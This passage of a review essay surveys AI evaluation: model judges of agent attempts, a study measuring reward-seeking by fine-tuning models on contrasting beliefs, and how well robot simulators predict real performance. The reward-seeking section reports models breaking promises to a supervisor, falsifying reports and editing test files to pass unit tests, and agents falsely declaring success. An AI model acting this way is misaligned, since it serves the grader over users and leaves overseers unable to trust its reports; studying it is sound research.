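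Newer judges also tend to accept failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models on 1,019 attempts at tasks on websites, phones and desktop computers. Three people labelled each attempt, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. On 284 especially hard cases, the best judge was right less than 70% of the time and the average judge 52%. The most common problem was an agent that declared success after failing. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains that passing a failed attempt is worse than failing a successful one, because a false pass certifies a broken agent while a false fail only requires another attempt.

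Sun and colleagues found the most accurate judges, such as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, too expensive for the millions of verdicts that training can require. They trained two smaller judges on about 100,000 examples and report that these are nearly as accurate as the best models, at a thirtieth to a sixtieth of the cost.

Some mistakes are hard for a judge to notice even when it only has to label them. For example, an agent might buy the right item and several others. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 of the AgentRewardBench attempts. The judges detected pointless repetition well, with F1 scores of 84–90%, but the language models that wrote out their verdicts scored only 27–34% on unintended side effects. Only 19 of the attempts had side effects, so the 27–34% range is imprecise. A rule that inspects only the requested item could also miss side effects.

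Despite these weaknesses, a model judge can already compete with rules as a training reward. *SeekJudge* (2026) reports the first judge to match or surpass a benchmark's own rules in this role, as measured by the trained agent's success on test tasks. Its system uses several models and separates finding the relevant evidence from extracting it. Errors in the rules may have helped the judge match them. In 71 cases where a model judge and the rules disagreed, people who did not know the source of each verdict agreed with the judge more often.

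### Learning what the grader rewards

A model can also learn to aim for whatever its grader rewards, even if that conflicts with what the user or developer wants. This is difficult to detect, because a model that serves the user and one that serves the grader behave identically whenever the two want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model had learned about each:

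1. They generated thousands of articles, memos and other documents describing a world in which an automated grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite.
2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each used the first style.

If R₁ and R₂ are those two rates, the measure is

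Δ = log[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − log[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive value means the model's style followed the grader more than it followed the users. The researchers repeated the test, replacing the users with either OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other three parties. Preferences among those three changed comparatively little.

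In another test, about honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool. It could then complete its task only by breaking that promise. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while the leadership demanded honesty. The other set swapped these priorities.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
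|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was therefore honest mainly when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because the evidence comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks, and the fine-tuning could have changed the models in other ways.

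A programmed check does not prevent this problem. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the reward. This model had learned to pass the tests by editing the test files. On one coding style, the gap in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For a second model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

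A model can also raise its score from a learned judge by persuading it, as RIFL's early models did with self-praise. No experiment has yet applied Højmark and colleagues' test to two copies of a model that differ only in whether a program or a judge rewarded them, so it is unknown which kind of reward encourages the habit more.

Making either kind of grader more accurate would remove opportunities to earn reward for the wrong behaviour, but it would not establish why the model behaves well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, notes that even a model trained with a perfect grader could behave differently when nothing is grading it. An agent trained with flawless checks and a flawless judge of tact might still post rude comments about bicycles if it had reason to conclude that neither would be applied to them.

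## Do synthetic benchmarks predict performance in realistic settings?

Most experiments that compare rewards take place in grid worlds, simulators or fixed sets of test tasks, because real robots are slow and expensive to run. The results are useful outside the benchmark only if it has predictive validity, meaning that its scores predict performance in realistic settings.

A synthetic benchmark can differ from a realistic setting in its language, scenes and tasks. It may use template commands such as "put a mug on the tray" instead of the varied and misspelled requests that people type, simulated rooms and physics instead of real ones, and a fixed list of tasks instead of whatever a user might ask. An agent may handle one of these differences but fail at another.

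Scores can fall in real settings with or without a change in the ranking of methods. The size of the fall matters to someone deciding whether to put a robot to work, but someone choosing between two rewards mainly needs to know which will do better. The table gives made-up success rates, in percent, for four methods on a benchmark and in two real settings.

| Method | Benchmark | Warehouse | Kitchen |
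|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 40 | 55 |
| B | 70 | 35 | 60 |
| C | 60 | 30 | 65 |
| D | 50 | 25 | 70 |

In the warehouse, every method's score halves, but A is still the best choice and D the worst. In the kitchen, the average score falls only from 65% to 62.5%, but the ranking reverses, so anyone who chose the method with the highest benchmark score would pick the worst one.

Researchers usually measure this agreement with Pearson's correlation, r, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. It is 1 for the warehouse and −1 for the kitchen. Spearman's correlation does the same for ranks alone. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out that a rank correlation treats a swap between two nearly equal policies like a swap between a good one and a bad one. They propose the mean maximum rank violation:

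MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|

Here Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, N is the number of policies, and the maximum covers only the policies j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i. In the kitchen, the largest gaps in real success rate for the four policies are 15, 10, 10 and 15 percentage points, which average to an MMRV of 0.125. In the warehouse, the MMRV is 0.

### Template commands and human commands

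In *Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text*, Hill, Mokrá and colleagues (2020) trained agents on template commands in a simulated 3D room, then gave them commands that people had typed. In the harder of two tasks, the room held a bed, a tray and three movable objects. A programmed check gave a reward of 1 when the right object was resting on the right piece of furniture.

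To collect human commands, the researchers showed people a red object and a white bed or tray, and asked them to tell somebody to put one on the other without mentioning the colours. The answers included "Keep the cup in atub". The human commands used 180 different words, compared with 19 in the templates.

Some of the agents learned language from scratch, while others used BERT, a network pretrained on a large amount of text. Some also trained with artificial typing errors, in which each character had a 1% chance of being replaced by one from a neighbouring key. The table gives success rates in percent for some of the agents.

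| Agent | Template commands | Both nouns changed to synonyms | Human commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Whole words, no pretraining | 99 | 3 | 36 |
| Word pieces and typing errors, no pretraining | 97 | 13 | 56 |
| BERT, word vectors averaged | 99 | 57 | 49 |
| BERT with an extra trained layer | 99 | 47 | 43 |
| BERT with an extra trained layer and typing errors | 98 | 70 | 70 |
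| People controlling the agent | Not tested | Not tested | 69 |

Every agent did worse on human commands than on templates, and the template scores did not predict how much worse. The ten agents trained only on this task scored between 97% and 99% on templates, and between 36% and 70% on human commands. Across those ten, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.3. In the easier task, finding a named object and lifting it, the correlation is about 0.4.

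The synonym test did not reliably predict performance on human commands either. The agent that averaged BERT's word vectors scored 44 points higher than the word-piece agent on synonyms but seven points lower on human commands. Human commands contain typing errors and unusual phrasing as well as synonyms, and the word-piece agent had been trained on typing errors.

The drop in the best agent's success rate from 98% to 70% probably overstates its weakness. Five people who tried to carry out such commands succeeded 69% of the time, because some commands were ambiguous or named the wrong object. The experiment tests only the policy's understanding of language. The programmed check was given the objects that the command referred to, whereas a reward model would have had to identify them from words like "atub".

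### Navigation in real rooms

In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested nine navigation agents in a real room and in a 3D scan of the same room. The agents had to reach a set of coordinates, so the experiment involved no language. All nine were trained by reinforcement learning in Habitat, the simulator used for a public competition that year, but they had different sensors and training settings. Each agent made 45 runs on a real robot, and the runs for all nine took about 40 hours in total.

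With the competition's settings, nearly every agent succeeded almost every time in simulation, but their success rates in the real world varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was 0.18. On a score that also rewards short routes, the correlation was 0.60, and the simulator put nine of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

A flaw in the simulated physics largely caused the mismatch between simulated and real results. Agents in Habitat slid along walls when they hit them, and they had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stops when it touches something. The programmed reward correctly recorded that the agents reached their goals in simulation, but they did so by routes the real robot couldn't take.

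Kadian and colleagues then searched for test settings that made the simulator better at predicting real performance. With sliding turned off and no random error in the agents' movements, the correlation rose to 0.84 for success and 0.88 for the route score, though five pairs of agents were still in the wrong order. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because they chose the settings that gave the best match for these nine agents in this room. Nine agents are also too few for a precise estimate, and a 95% confidence interval for the 0.84 correlation is about 0.41 to 0.97.

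*What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023), a later study of robots trained on real demonstrations, also found that simulated tests predicted real performance better when they matched the real conditions more closely, for example in the number of demonstrations.

In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Anderson, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) tested an agent that had been trained in simulation to follow directions written by people. They put it on a wheeled robot in an unfamiliar office and gave it 111 sets of directions, averaging 25 words each. An attempt succeeded if the robot stopped within three metres of the goal.

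| Test | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| Simulated copy of the office | 55.9 |
| Simulated copy with photographs from the robot's camera | 52.0 |
| Real robot with a map made in advance | 46.8 |
| Real robot without a map | 22.5 |

The largest loss came from removing the map. In the simulator, the agent picks its next position from a list of places it can reach. Without a map, a second network had to suggest those places, and it sometimes proposed a spiral staircase or missed a gap between bookshelves. The agent's ability to interpret directions therefore seems to have transferred better than the final score of 22.5% suggests. Since the researchers tested only one agent, the result shows how far scores can fall but not whether agents would rank the same outside the simulator.

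### Matching a simulator to a robot arm

Li and colleagues used simulated environments, called SIMPLER, to test policies that had learned from real robots. They tuned the simulated arm until recorded commands moved it the same way they had moved the real arm. They also placed photographs of the real background behind the simulated objects and copied real textures onto those objects.

For six policies on three types of task, the correlation between simulated and real success averaged 0.92, with an MMRV of 0.056. An easier check, each policy's error in predicting recorded movements, gave a correlation of only 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375.

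The simulator also predicted a weakness that the researchers later observed on a real robot. In simulation, the success rate of one policy, Octo-Base, ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the colour and texture of the arm. When the researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance fell more than that of a policy that had been less affected by the arm's appearance in simulation.

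Three of the six policies were the same model saved at the beginning of training, 15% of the way through, and at the end. Policies that differ this much are easy to rank, but training the same starting policy with two different rewards usually produces a smaller difference.

SIMPLER has been less reliable for newer policies. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compares three simulators with a real robot, using five vision-language-action models and nine tasks. The average rank correlation was 0.40 for SIMPLER, 0.575 for VLA-Arena and 0.70 for REALM.

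Those averages combine very different results. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies in the same order as the real tests when the wording of the instructions changed, but its rank correlation with those tests was zero when the lighting or image quality changed. Some of the disagreement may come from the real tests, which gave each policy only 45 attempts under each type of change.

Briefly fine-tuning the policies on data from REALM raised its average rank correlation to 0.875, probably because the policies no longer had trouble with its unfamiliar images. More fine-tuning could lower the correlation, because once a policy has memorised the simulator's movements, its score no longer measures how well it handles change.

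### Tasks that the testers choose

Testing policies on a fixed set of tasks can rank them wrongly, even on real hardware. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch et al., 2025) lets evaluators at seven universities choose their own tasks. An evaluator arranges a scene, writes an instruction and runs two policies on it without knowing which is which. The evaluator then scores each attempt from 0 to 100 and says which was better. An algorithm combines these preferences into a ranking.

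The researchers collected 612 such comparisons among seven policies. To check the ranking, they had the evaluators also run the other five policies on every task, making 4,284 attempts in total. The ranking from paired comparisons agreed with the full results better than a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 attempts per policy did.

The comparison is biased toward RoboArena's method, because the full results came from the same scenes and instructions as the paired comparisons. It is still a reason to distrust a ranking based on a few tasks. RoboArena also differs from everyday use, since its evaluators were robotics researchers who all used the same type of arm.

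Evaluators regularly gave two attempts the same score but still preferred one, for example because the robot had moved more quickly or confidently. A sparse binary reward would treat two such successes as equal, apart from any time discount.

Real tests can also misrank policies by chance when they use few attempts. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 60% and 50%. If each makes 20 attempts, the worse policy records more successes about 21% of the time and ties about 10% of the time. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *AnyRank*, note that robotics papers commonly use 20 to 30 attempts, and that the risk grows with the number of policies. Seven policies form 21 pairs. If each comparison had an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 66%.

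The method caps the chance of any error in the whole ranking at a level chosen in advance. It gives more attempts to the policies that are hardest to tell apart, and it can use simulated results to decide where to begin. If the simulator is wrong, the method needs more real attempts, but the cap on errors still holds. On real data, including RoboArena's, it needed up to 50% fewer attempts than other methods with similar guarantees.

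### New simulators and the RoboArena ranking

RoboArena gave simulator developers a public ranking to compare with. In *PolaRiS*, Jain, Zhang and colleagues (2025) turned short videos of real rooms into simulated rooms, fine-tuned four policies on about 350 simulated demonstrations from other scenes, and compared the results with both RoboArena and their own real tests. *RoboLab* (2026) also uses RoboArena's results, while *WorldComposer* (2026) reports paired tests on three tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics simulator with a video model that generates what the robot's cameras would show, and uses GPT-4o to score the videos.

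| Simulator | Real tests | Policies | Pearson's r | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues | Six rooms | 4 | 0.90 on average | Not given |
| Jain and colleagues | RoboArena | 4 | 0.98 | Not given |
| *RoboLab* | RoboArena | 4 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| *WorldComposer* | Three tasks | 4 | 0.91 | Not given |
| *RoboWorld* | RoboArena | 8 | 0.989 | 0.970 |

These correlations are high, but most were calculated from only four policies each. Four policies have 24 possible orders, so a simulator that ranked them at random would get the order exactly right about 4% of the time. A correlation of 0.90 from four points has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1. Jain and colleagues have stronger evidence than this interval suggests, because their lowest correlation in any of the six rooms was 0.81. With eight policies, the interval for the video model is much narrower,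 from about 0.94 to 1.

The results are also not independent, because the studies tested many of the same policies. PolaRiS and RoboLab both tested π0, π0-FAST, π0.5 and a policy built on the model PaliGemma, and *MESA* (2026) tested a similar set. MESA's ranking matches RoboArena's for the two strongest policies but reverses the other two in its single-arm tests. If π0.5 is much better than the rest, many simulators will rank it first, and their agreement is little evidence that they could separate two closely matched policies.

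Some validation tests cannot show whether a benchmark ranks methods correctly. *X2Real* (2026) tests one policy and reports a correlation between simulated and real success of 0.96 on general manipulation tasks and 0.74 on all tasks. This correlation shows only whether tasks that are hard in reality are also hard in simulation. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) compares three policies, but on only one task. Two succeeded and one failed, both in simulation and in reality.

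How well simulation predicts real performance also depends on the type of task. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulated results and 752 real RoboArena attempts at picking up objects. For opening and closing things, the correlations were positive but less certain because fewer real attempts were available. Jain and colleagues caution that current simulators are poor at modeling soft objects and complicated contact, which RoboArena's evaluators could include in their tests.

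### High scores without the instruction

Jain and colleagues also fine-tuned their four policies on LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark used in many of the reward experiments. Nearly all the policies scored between 90% and 95%, but their performance on real robots ranged from poor to good. When every method scores close to the maximum, small differences in score are weak evidence of which is better.

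A robot may be able to score highly without following the instruction. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language-action model without the instructions and compared it with one that received them. The table gives their success rates in percent. RoboCasa is a simulated kitchen benchmark.

| Test | Without instructions | With instructions |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa, 24 tasks | 44.6 | 47.8 |
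| LIBERO-Spatial | 90.2 | 97.8 |
| LIBERO-Object | 99.6 | 98.8 |
| LIBERO-Long | 86.0 | 92.0 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 9.8 | 97.4 |

In most of these tests, the scene is enough to identify the task. If a can and an open drawer always appear with the instruction to put the can in the drawer, the policy can succeed without using it. In LIBERO-Goal, however, the same bowls, stove and drawer appear with several instructions, so the policy needs the instruction to identify the task.

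The experiment by Lian and colleagues supports the claim that success on RoboCasa and three of the four LIBERO sets is not evidence of following instructions. This is narrower than their conclusion that ordinary policies often ignore language. The policy that received instructions scored 97.4% on LIBERO-Goal, so it used them when the task required them.

The shortcut also failed in unfamiliar surroundings. After training on two large collections of real robot recordings, the policy without instructions almost never succeeded in SIMPLER's environments. A policy of the same design that received instructions succeeded 55.2% of the time.

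The same weakness could affect a test of reward models. If every scene allows only one sensible task, a reward model that ignored the instruction and only recognised sensible outcomes would seem accurate. Luo and colleagues could detect Robometer's wrong-drawer errors only because their cabinet had more than one drawer.

Policies' scores differ more on LIBERO-Plus, the version of LIBERO with altered conditions, than on LIBERO itself. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues on auxiliary objectives, scores were about half as high on LIBERO-Plus, and the lead of the policy that learned to predict future video grew from under two points to almost ten.

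However, a harder simulated test does not necessarily predict real-world performance better. When Cui and colleagues added a similar objective to a policy with more pretraining, success barely changed on LIBERO-Plus but rose by about 19 points on a real robot. The real-robot tests used different tasks and demonstrations, so the results don't contradict each other, but testing only on LIBERO-Plus would have made the objective look useless.

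### Would a ranking of rewards hold on a real robot?

Most of these validation studies compare policies that differ in design, sensors or training data. A simulator that ranks such policies correctly could still rank reward functions in the wrong order.

Reinforcement learning can exploit a simulator's flaws, such as Habitat letting agents slide along walls. The policies in the SIMPLER and PolaRiS tests had little chance to discover such flaws because they had learned by imitation, mostly from real robots. A policy that practises for thousands of attempts inside a simulator has more chance to find them, so the reward that produces the highest simulated score might be the one that best teaches the policy to exploit the physics.

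Another reason is that a reward model's accuracy depends on the images it receives. Robometer ranked real recordings well but ranked simulated LIBERO attempts hardly better than chance. Training with it sharply raised success on a real arm but lowered it on LIBERO-Long, though the tasks and algorithms differed, so this is not a controlled comparison. Still, a researcher who tested Robometer only on LIBERO might have rejected a reward that can work well on a real robot. A programmed checker has the advantage in simulation, where it receives exact positions that a real robot would have to estimate.

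Luo and colleagues ran a small direct test by putting their simulation-trained drawer policies on a real robot. Both in simulation and on the robot, the policy trained with the programmed reward opened the correct drawer most often, followed by the one trained with Robometer and then the starting policy. All three success rates were a little more than a third lower on the real robot.

The ranking by success is weak evidence, because the two trained policies were only 2.5 points apart on the real robot, and confirming a gap that small would take nearly 1,900 attempts per policy. The gap in mistakes was much larger, with the policy trained with Robometer opening the wrong drawer on the real robot more than twice as often as the one trained with the programmed reward. The order was the same in simulation. The experiment compared one programmed reward with one learned reward on a single task,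 and it did not vary how often the reward arrived.

Other evidence about learned rewards either comes from a single kind of setting or compares settings that differ in too many ways. In experiments run entirely in simulation, Lee and Wagenmaker found a correlation of 0.83 between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success. AGILE scored 99.5% in the block world and 15.1% in new simulated houses, but the two experiments used different tasks, images and learning algorithms.

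A fuller test would train copies of one policy in simulation with four rewards: sparse and dense versions of both a programmed and a learned reward. Running the trained policies on a real robot would show whether the skills learned under each reward transfer. Repeating the training on the robot, with a person or sensors in place of the programmed checker, would show whether the same reward is best for learning there. The two tests could favor different rewards, since a reward that encourages a policy to exploit flaws in the simulated physics might work well when training on a real robot, where those flaws don't exist.
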